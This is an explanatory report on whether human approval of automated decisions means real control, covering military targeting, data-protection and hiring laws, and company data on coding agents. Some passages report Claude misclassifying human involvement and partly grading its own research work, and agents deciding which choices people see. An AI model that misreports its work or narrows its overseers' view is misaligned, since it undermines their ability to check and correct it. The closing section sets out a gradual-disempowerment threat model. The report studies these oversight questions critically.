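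In all these studies, the researchers planted errors or chose the cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers supervise software agents, notes that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and that studies of real use are only beginning. Professionals at work know their own systems and have to live with the consequences of a mistake, which should make them more careful than volunteers. But they also have deadlines and review the same agent for months.

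### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can classify an approaching object and recommend firing at it, or fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

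In the Tornado's case, a human crew approved the shot. According to Britain's accident report, the system misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew operating the system had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They tried to check the target with the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, received no reply, and fired. They had been trained more to recognise threats in general than to spot false alarms. Their approval added almost nothing to the computer's classification, because they had no other source of information that could have contradicted it in time.

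Nobody seems to have approved the second shot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the unit's system reported an incoming ballistic missile and an officer gave the order to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had meant only to prepare for a decision to fire, but in effect made that decision by giving the order.

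Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default. The Defense Science Board, which later examined the Patriot's performance, found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Automation bias is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the crews may have been doing what the army had taught them.

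Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The reports also said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers knew about 10% of its identifications were wrong. The magazine Responsible Statecraft concludes that the people in the loop gave the algorithm's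 decisions "a veneer of authorization".

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military directives. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation to argue that officers' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

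Both accounts could be accurate, because the military's reply describes what analysts must do and the officers described what some of them did. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, what they looked at and how many targets they rejected would help settle the matter.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, while at an hour each, 25 officers would need about six months without a day off. Nobody has shown that officers reviewed the whole list at either speed. But an army that wants to act on a list of that length within weeks needs either a very large staff or very short reviews, and commanders make that choice. If they also set the confidence level required to accept a name, they may have decided more about who is attacked than the officer who approves each name.

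### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI reduces the time available to intervene. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

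Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war with Iran, had already said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The witnesses could accept this and still worry about how much a final decision means when the steps before it take seconds.

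Software that gathers in seconds what once took a day could improve judgement if officers spend the time saved on checking. The danger is that armies use that time to attack more targets instead. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. An officer reviewing those 50 in eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each. Shereshevsky is more worried that an army's limited capacity would no longer restrain it, even if every target were lawful.

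A House bill introduced in July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of such systems, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). The "or" means that oversight alone could meet the requirement, and someone who oversees 50 strikes a day may not approve any of them individually.

### Who benefits from having a person there?

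Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 40 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Green also objects that the rules make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting an algorithm decide who gets welfare can adopt it by promising that an official will review each case. If the official rarely changes the outcome, the algorithm is in effect still deciding, which the public would not have accepted.

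Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review both. The evidence from doctors complicates the argument, because physicians with a language model did better than physicians alone. People can be poor at catching a system's mistakes and still get better results with it than without it. But Green is right that an agency should have to show this for its own staff and its own system.

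The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but found no basis for charging the company. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking at a phone. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and the experiments on vigilance suggest that people tend to lose attention in such jobs.

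The two arguments fit together because a reviewer makes a system easier to approve beforehand and easier to excuse afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* similarly argues that technology companies can set up a review department instead of reconsidering a risky product, which shifts the burden to reviewers with little power.

### When review works

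Time is the easiest condition to check. In a lobbying letter to Congress, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". How much time is enough depends on how long a proper check takes. A minute might be enough to check a duplicate invoice, but it was not enough for the Patriot crew. Even ample time helps only if people use it to reconsider. In *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), participants took longer when they used a decision aid, but they had mostly made up their minds before consulting it.

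The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system under review. An accountant can compare an invoice with the original order, but a summary written by the assistant may repeat the assistant's mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working, because reviewing the output misses some errors and comes too late to stop irreversible actions.

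Independent sources can all be wrong at once. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos, who commanded the platoon, gave the order to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. No AI was involved. Ramos thinks a system that could flag contradictions might have helped, but still wants a person to make the decision in close combat. The decisions of a person working with a machine should be compared with those people make alone, which are often far from perfect.

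A reviewer has the authority to refuse if their refusal takes effect and they don't lose their job for it. An accountant whose manager counts invoices cleared per hour can formally refuse to approve one, but is penalized for doing so. Refusing is harder in an army because of rank. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that current tests of AI models provide little information about how people use them under stress in a hierarchy.

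Overseers also have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, as Green told the *Financial Times* in a remark that the Ford School (2025) quotes. Suppose the accountant receives 400 payments in an eight-hour day. A proper check takes five minutes, so the accountant can check 96 and must approve the other 304 without one. The company could ask the assistant to choose which 96 to check, but then the assistant decides what a person sees. It could instead have the accountant check every payment above $5,000 and a random sample of the rest, which leaves that choice with people. Either way, the manager who gave one accountant 400 payments a day has decided that about three-quarters of them will go out on the assistant's judgement.

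## How do laws decide whether a person or a machine made a decision?

Some legal rights and duties apply only when a machine makes a decision, so lawmakers need a test for cases in which software recommends something and a person approves it. The EU, Britain, New York City and California each have their own test, so one law may cover an employer's use of a piece of software but another may not. Rules for AI agents mostly use autonomy for other purposes, such as deciding how much supervision a system needs.

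### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

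A strict reading of "solely" would be easy to get around. A bank could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommended, or buy the recommendation from another company and say that the bank itself decided. The EU's Court of Justice considered a purchased recommendation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that gives its business customers scores predicting how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she said was wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information, and its customers made the decisions.

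The court had to check three conditions. First, there must be a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure", and the court interpreted the term broadly enough to include a calculated score. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing. The score met this condition because SCHUFA's system produced it automatically from personal data. Since the court treated the score itself as the decision, whether someone at the bank looked at it afterwards didn't matter for this condition.

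The third condition is a significant effect on the person, which depended on how the bank used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and refuse applicants with a low one "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22.

The court also had a practical reason for this reading. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not, so OQ would be unable to get the explanation she had a right to. As the lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

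The court's test was how lenders use the scores, regardless of how SCHUFA described its own role. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of that use. The court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". If a bank rejects 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that rate doesn't show whether its staff follow the score or read each file and find the same unpaid debts that lowered it. A scoring company's duties also depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know.

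The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states left the change out.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with new articles that took effect on 5 February 2026. In the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

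The test may not have changed much. When the legal charity Public Law Project opposed the bill in written evidence to Parliament, it already described the old right as one against computers making significant decisions "without meaningful human involvement". It objected that the bill removed this right for all decisions except those using "special category" data, such as health records. An organisation may now let a machine make most other decisions if it tells the person, lets them put their case and contest the decision, and has someone step in if they ask. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

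A ban on automated decisions gave companies good reason to have an employee approve the machine's output and call the decision human. Companies now have less to lose by admitting that the machine decided, so they could become more honest about it. But applicants may reach a person only after the machine has refused them and they have complained.

Organisations still need to know what "meaningful" requires. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, says that a review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent. Britain's data protection regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. A minister can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular types of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could quickly give companies a clear answer,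 but they could also make a brief click count as meaningful involvement in law, regardless of how often experiments show that reviewers catch errors.

*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, sets parallel rules for law enforcement and also applies the test when a decision is reconsidered. Anyone judging whether the reconsideration was meaningful must consider how far it, too, relied on profiling. An officer who responds to a complaint by running the same risk profile again may therefore not count as having reconsidered the decision.

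### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the results and post a notice with the job listing. The law as passed covered tools that substantially assist or replace a person's discretion, so a score that a recruiter found very helpful could qualify.

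The city's final rule narrowed which tools the law covers. According to *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law*, a guide from the compliance software company FairNow, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole criterion, is the most significant one, or overrides a human decision. A tool can now help a lot and still fall outside the law, as long as something else counts for more.

The factor with the most official weight may not have the most influence on a decision. Suppose an employer weights interviews at 60% and a software score at 40%, both marked out of 10. If the interviewers give every candidate a 7 or an 8 while the software's scores range from 2 to 10, interviews can separate two candidates by at most 0.6 points in the weighted total, but the software can separate them by up to 3.2. The software largely determines the ranking, yet an employer that judges significance by the official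 weights could conclude that the law doesn't apply.

Employers make this judgement themselves. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or fewer than one employer in twenty in each case. The study's conclusion is cautious because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool is out of scope.

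The regulator has not done much better than the students. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found one.

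### What dropped out of California's rules

California's privacy regulator has written rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" used for significant decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and education. An earlier draft, as summarized by the law firm Baker McKenzie, covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it. The regulator's board approved a narrower version in July 2025. It covers only technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*.

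According to the National Law Review, "substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that the definition excludes decisions that involve a person. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are more specific than Britain's single word "meaningful", and an inspector could check at least the last one from written records.

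The final rules mainly dropped software that shapes a decision without replacing the person who makes it. Suppose a recruiter reads every application carefully but gives a software score more weight than anything else. The software arguably facilitates the decision substantially, so the draft would have covered it. The final rules do not cover it, so applicants lose the rights that come with coverage, including the right to opt out in some cases.

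Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* reports that the agency also removed behavioural advertising and all references to artificial intelligence from the rules. The news site StateScoop attributes the second change to pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups. One member of the public worried that companies would now call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition, whatever its name. That seems right. Deleting "artificial intelligence" attracted attention, but it took far fewer systems out of the rules than deleting "facilitate" did.

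### One hiring tool under four laws

The table applies the four tests to two recruiters who use the same scoring software and reject almost everyone who scores below 50. One glances at each score and then decides. The other is the careful recruiter from the California example.

| Law | Recruiter who glances at the score | Recruiter who studies each application but gives the score the most weight |
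|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | Probably applies | May well apply, because low scores nearly always lead to rejection |
| Britain | Probably applies, but mostly requires safeguards | Probably does not apply |
| New York City | Applies | Applies |
| California | Probably applies | Does not apply |

All four tests depend on what happens in the employer's office, so nobody could fill in this table by examining the software. The employer usually describes what happens there, and a regulator who doubted that description would need records of how the recruiters reviewed each file.

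An AI agent makes this harder because it can take several steps before anyone checks its work. Suppose an agent searches 500 applications and gives the recruiter a shortlist of 20, which the recruiter studies for an afternoon. The recruiter is meaningfully involved in choosing among the 20, but nobody looked at the other 480. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that leaving them off the list could be a decision in its own right, even though the employer would call it preparation.

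### What autonomy does in the EU's AI Act

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but the Act doesn't set out any levels. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the phrase excludes only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. A program can meet this condition even if a person types in all the data, as long as it generates a result that the person hasn't specified exactly. The definition includes other conditions, but practically every AI agent meets this one, regardless of how independent it is.

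The strictest duties for AI systems on the market depend instead on the system's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting CVs and for credit scoring among the "high-risk" uses. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider (usually the maker) says in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Including sales material is useful because a company can't advertise an agent for screening job applicants and then rely on a manual that says otherwise. But the purpose is still the company's own description, whereas Britain's test for self-driving cars also requires the vehicle to be capable of driving safely. Actual use can matter too, since the Act can transfer the provider's duties to a customer who repurposes an ordinary office assistant to screen applicants.

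A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the four conditions, and meeting any one of them can qualify a system for the exemption. They cover narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already finished, spotting patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. All four depend on what the system "is intended to" do. Software that only converts CVs to a single format would probably qualify.

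Adding a human reviewer has a different effect under the EU AI Act than in California. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission took the view that human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change the system's purpose, according to the law firm Freshfields. Human involvement may still support an argument that the system only does preparatory work. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, several agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. So an employer could not have one agent find candidates, another score them and a third write the rejections, and then claim that each did only preparatory work. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification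 2026* (2026).

Autonomy matters more under the Act once a system is high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider decides on the oversight measures before the system goes on sale, then either builds them in or leaves them for the customer to carry out. Because the Act has no scale for autonomy, the provider also has to judge how autonomous its own system is.

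That judgement can become outdated. An agent that asked for approval ten times a day when it went on sale may ask once a week after two years of updates. Providers must monitor their systems in use, and a "substantial modification" can require a new assessment, but the Act excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in its first assessment. A provider that planned from the start for its agent to ask less often might therefore never have to repeat the assessment.

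None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In May 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

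### Singapore's framework and US standards for agents

Singapore's government published a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide, so it creates no category that triggers a legal duty. Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents should assess the risk of each use based on the agent's level of autonomy and other factors, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists as tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, and the complexity of the task.

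The framework also treats autonomy as something an organisation can limit. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define significant checkpoints that require a person's approval. In the terms used for the office assistant, this is mostly a matter of permission. The maker's description matters less than in the AI Act, because the organisation sets the limits for its own agent. Singapore's regulator recognises that approval can become a formality, and Computer Weekly quotes its warning that more capable agents bring "greater automation bias".

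The United States has started with technical standards. In February 2026 a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative for agents "capable of autonomous actions" (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). Its three areas of work are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). As launched, the initiative attached no duty to any level of autonomy and had no test for whether a person or an agent made a decision.

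Work on agent identity could still help with such a test. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on a concept paper on the subject, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If an agent logs in with its user's name and password, the company's records show the user rejecting an applicant or paying an invoice, even if the agent acted alone. An agent with its own identity would leave a separate trail, so an investigator could at least see which of them took the action.

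## Has relabelling hidden a handover of decisions to machines?

The charge against rewriting autonomy categories is that machines now make decisions people used to make, and that the wording of the categories either kept others from noticing or ended a duty that would have applied. Either claim can be true without the other. A company that announces "our assistant now pays invoices under $500 without asking" has handed over a decision without hiding it. A committee can also completely rewrite a definition while pilots, drivers and programmers keep making the same decisions as before.

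### How far people leave coding agents alone

The most detailed public records of whether people or machines make the decisions concern coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with the company's own agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 individual actions taken by agents that customers built on its models, such as running a command or sending a message.

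Anthropic timed each stretch of work by Claude Code, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. So only a few ambitious users were leaving the agent alone for much longer. Duration is only a rough measure of how many decisions the agent makes, since a faster model makes the same choices in less time.

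Approval settings are more relevant to this question. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In the older terms, these users moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop", while the default setting was still to ask for approval.

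Some of the difference may come from who keeps using the product. All the accounts in the approval data were created after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start. Interruptions are also imperfect evidence of careful watching. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

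Among customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude had sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the true shares are probably lower. The figures also cover only one period, so they can't show whether people have handed over more decisions to machines.

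Data on Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence of change. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As tasks became more complex, Claude's requests for clarification increased faster than users' interruptions did, so Claude increasingly determined when a person got involved. When it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. People still made those choices, but Claude decided which ones to bring to them, which is the same problem as the office assistant deciding which actions are "important".

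### Research inside the AI companies

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Running time is weak evidence of who decides, though. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

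In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeeded without intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, and it warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could greatly affect the overall rate, because the agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code for running finished models. If researchers had delegated only the harder coding work in March, and monitoring had made up 39% of what they delegated by October, the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

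Whether the agents improved or the researchers chose different tasks, agents finished a larger share of the delegated work without anyone stepping in. The kind of decision handed to them matters more to the question of who decides. Judging whether a training run looks healthy is a much narrower job than deciding what to train, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. The company says its people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

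Anthropic's own index shows that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Grading error is unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise, but I would put little weight on the exact figure.

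At Google, AI now writes most new code, but people still make decisions about it. AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concludes that people remain involved even as parts of AI research become automated, and that AI research and development as a whole has not accelerated significantly. But "involved" is a loose standard. It could describe someone who typed one instruction or someone who rewrote half the code.

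Outside these companies, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of OpenAI's Codex. More than 10% ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. That rise may have started from a very small base. The length of a task also doesn't show how often the user checked on the agent, but it is hard to follow three agents closely at once.

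### A count by outsiders

All of these figures come from companies that sell agents, or from researchers working with them. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* instead uses public records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It covers 230 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that agents wrote and projects accepted between 7 May and 5 June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer recorded on GitHub. The share with a recorded reviewer ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code. The median time from proposal to acceptance was 11 minutes for Codex.

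In a later version of the count, which covered 268 pull requests, Amplifying reported that 54.5% had no reviewer. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier one, because Amplifying was still adding agents and correcting how it identifies them, so the difference may not reflect a rapid handover. The count also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the code. The programmer who started the agent may have read every line before accepting a change that had no reviewer, and a listed reviewer may have approved a change after barely reading it.

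There is good evidence that decisions in coding have moved to machines, though how much is uncertain. Companies with different products and methods report change in the same direction, and the use of agents is spreading. Anthropic noted in a follow-up study that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Nobody has published comparable records for weapons or hiring.

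### Four tests for a hidden handover

To find out whether wording concealed a handover, four questions can be put to any category that people have rewritten:

- Would the old definition put today's systems in a different category?
- Did the wording change after the systems it affects were in use?
- Did a duty fall away?
- Can outsiders still count who makes the decisions?

The case that relabelling hid a handover is strongest where the old definition would classify the system differently, the definition changed after the system came into use, the change removed a duty, and outsiders can't count the decisions involved. The last column of the table shows whether the wording hid a handover and how much confidence the evidence supports.

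| Case | Different answer under the old wording? | Changed after use began? | Duty lost? | Can outsiders count? | Hidden handover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive, 2023 | Same category, but some weapons newly exempt from review | Apparently before use, for the newly exempt weapons | Yes, senior review for some defensive weapons | No | Not shown; low confidence, because use is secret |
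| Geneva text, 2026 | Yes, it covers weapons that Britain and China had left out | Yes, by decades | No | No | No; high confidence |
| Level 2 city driving | No | Yes, but only the labels | No, the duties never began | Crashes only | Partly, because the level stayed the same; medium confidence |
| AI company thresholds | Possibly | Yes, as models came close | Yes, though some safeguards were already in place | Only from what companies release | Partly; medium confidence |
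| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes, compared with the draft | Yes | Only a proposed one | No | Not shown; medium confidence |

The texts of the American directive and the California rules clearly show that both now cover less, but evidence that machines took over decisions is missing. No public record shows that the Navy has put an exempt weapon on an uncrewed ship, or that recruiters began to rely more on scores after California dropped software that merely "facilitates" a decision from its rules. Officials made both changes in published documents, where Scharre and several law firms quickly found them. The changes are better described as removing a check that might have caught a later handover.

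The Geneva text, by contrast, brought the Harpy into the category. It also shows a weakness in the four tests, which detect only changes. Britain's 2011 definition hid more than most of the rewrites did, because it excluded every existing weapon from the start.

Relabelling is the wrong name for the problem with Level 2 driving, which is the best example of a category that stayed the same while the cars in it came to do more. A car that keeps its lane and a car that crosses a city unaided are both Level 2, as they would be under the old definitions. The second car's owner knows what it does, but a regulator knows less, because crash reports don't include how often owners intervene and the level alone gives no reason to ask. Keeping the level unchanged still has a sound safety argument, because the driver has to watch for failures that come without warning.

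The company thresholds come closest to supporting the charge that relabelling hid a handover. Decisions have moved to machines inside these companies, the wording of the thresholds changed as models approached them, and Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview would have been awkward under the old test. But the companies published the new wording, and Anthropic published the survey. The public lost an announcement that a model had crossed a threshold, which would have attracted far more attention than a revised policy.

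Anthropic may soon face this choice again. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic's current threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and gains on well-defined tasks may not carry over to open-ended research. Even so, a change to the threshold now would be harder to attribute to early ignorance than it was in 2024.

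### Labels that claim too much

Sellers also call products autonomous when people or simple software do the work. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner described "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand chatbots, assistants and older office automation as AI agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies that claim to sell agents actually do. The number is a rough judgement, because Gartner used its own criteria and sells advice to buyers.

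In a more extreme case, US prosecutors allege that an AI label hid work done by people. In April 2025 the Department of Justice charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had told them that the app used AI to complete online purchases. According to the indictment, its true automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand.

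The US Securities and Exchange Commission found a milder case at Presto Automation, which sold a drive-through ordering system to restaurants. The company said its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders still needed a person's help.

Counting products with "autonomous" or "agent" in their names would therefore overestimate the handover. The direction of the error in a label depends on the audience. A company gains by making its product sound more autonomous to investors and customers, and may gain by making it sound less autonomous to a regulator whose duties begin at a certain level. Tesla, for example, made Full Self-Driving sound more autonomous to investors and customers than to regulators.

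### Would an open handover be any safer?

Some researchers think people could lose control even if every label were accurate. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI seizing power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of that work, people lose this leverage. Each replacement can make sense to whoever chooses it, and those who hold back may lose to competitors. Losses in one area also weaken people in others, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the state.

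Better labels would help people anticipate a handover of decisions to machines, but would not give them the power to stop it. The argument is mostly about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. A person who still controls a capable AI might also gain influence from it, so much depends on who owns the systems and whether those systems do what their owners want.

One episode at OpenAI is consistent with both sides. In August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI found that growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction people imposed took effect, but the total amount of reinforcement learning hardly changed because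 researchers found other uses for valuable machines.

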